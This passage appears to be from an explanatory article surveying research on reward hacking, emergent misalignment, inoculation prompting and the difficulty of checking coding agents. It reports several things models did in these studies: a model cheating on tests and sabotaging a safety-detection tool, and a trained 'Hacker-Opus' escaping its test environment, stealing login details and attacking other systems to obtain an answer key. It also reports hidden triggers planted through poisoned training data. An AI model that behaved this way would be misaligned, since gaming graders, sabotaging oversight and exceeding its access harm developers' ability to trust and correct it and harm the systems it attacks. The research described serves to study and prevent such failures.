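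The model learned to cheat and also became deceptive in ways nobody had trained it to be. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weaker tool for detecting misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Researchers call this kind of spread from cheating to other misbehaviour "emergent misalignment". *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports some of the same spread in an attempt to reproduce the result with programming-contest problems.

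Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that after ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misbehaviour remained in some tests where it worked as an agent.

A method called inoculation prompting worked better. During training, the researchers told the model in its prompt that using the exploits was acceptable. They then tested the model without this permission. Emergent misalignment was 75% to 90% lower than in a model trained without inoculation prompting.

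MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models associate cheating with wider dishonesty because of the human text they learned from. Permission to cheat weakens that association, much as bluffing in poker doesn't make someone a liar elsewhere. According to the title of The Decoder's article, strict bans during training had the opposite effect. A model rewarded for breaking a ban may learn to break rules as well as to exploit tests. A user's ban on shortcuts doesn't carry this risk, because the user isn't rewarding the model for breaking it.

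*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) includes a prompt that directly permits cheating, with the instruction to "reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" because this will help developers find weak spots in their training tasks. The paper also found that training a model on invented documents did not protect it from emergent misalignment.

### Limits of inoculation

Inoculation mainly limits what else a model learns from cheating, and it stops the cheating itself less reliably. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic used inoculation to train Claude Opus 4.6. That model still often tried to cheat on an early version of MirrorCode.

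Results from smaller experiments differ on how much it reduces cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated almost every time with the training prompt and hardly ever without it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), another small model still cheated in 23% to 45% of cases, depending on the prompt used in the test.

More worryingly, Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models can seem safe in standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the one used in training. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that described this behaviour. When they reused this prompt with unrelated questions, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned, for example harmful or deceptive. The rate was 11.6% when the model had learned from its own wrong answers instead of another model's.

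Even a prompt with the opposite meaning can bring back the behaviour. In another experiment, models were trained with a prompt telling them to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, and some later adopted the unwanted character when told never to adopt one. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the strongest triggers put the model in an internal state close to the one the training prompt produced. The similarity between these states predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording did, so a person reading the prompts could easily miss a dangerous one.

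Two other common remedies are to mix harmless examples into the training data and to train a misaligned model on good examples afterwards. Both also left some bad behaviour that only certain prompts revealed. In a test of the first, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

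These experiments trained models on fixed examples, whereas Anthropic's model learned by reinforcement from its own attempts and reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues found that both differences usually reduced the problem but neither reliably removed it, so their rates may be too high for Anthropic's method.

### A model that cheats for the grader

In August 2026, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested what could happen if a developer made little effort to prevent reward hacking. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, they trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus, which they called Hacker-Opus, on 80 of the company's real training environments, all with known weaknesses.

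In simulated security tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its test environment, stole login details and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It did so even after describing one of those systems as real. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training may have contributed to recent security incidents involving AI agents.

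Yet Hacker-Opus behaved well when there was no clear grader and nothing to gain from misbehaving. Unlike the 2025 model, it showed no sign of sabotaging safety research. The researchers found its misalignment very hard to detect with normal behavioural tests. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model seeking a grader's approval may also do well on a safety test, because the test has a grader too.

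Good behaviour in conversation is therefore weak evidence about how an agent will act when it can see a score. A better test gives the agent a hard task, a visible score and a forbidden way to raise it. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers look for weaknesses in training tasks, monitor training runs, and use inoculation to limit the harm from any cheating they miss.

### Checking as the bottleneck

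The Qwen team argues that checking a coding agent's solution is becoming harder than producing one, contrary to the usual assumption, because agents can easily produce complex software that is hard for anyone to verify. An ideal checker would be cheap enough to use on a large scale, reflect what people really want, and be hard to fool. The team argues that each common type of checker falls short on one of these.

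| Checker | Cheap at scale | Reflects what people want | Hard to fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Yes | Only in part | Mostly |
| Another model | Yes | Yes | No, as the agent being trained improves |
| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

Users know best what they wanted, but they seldom say when they get it. The Qwen team studied more than 125,000 sessions between software engineers and a coding assistant. After the opening request, 20.0% of the engineers' messages expressed disapproval and only 3.5% expressed approval. The rest were neutral, often because the engineer moved on to the next request. Moving on could mean the work was good or the engineer hadn't yet noticed a fault.

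The Qwen team concludes that developers have to keep rebuilding their checks, as the team did with its list of shortcuts, because models learn to exploit any fixed check as they improve.

The argument is weaker where a computer can verify the whole result, as Lean does with mathematical proofs. Most office work and software cannot be checked so completely. Slower code reviews seem to have cancelled much of the gain from agents in the firms that Chen and Stratton studied.
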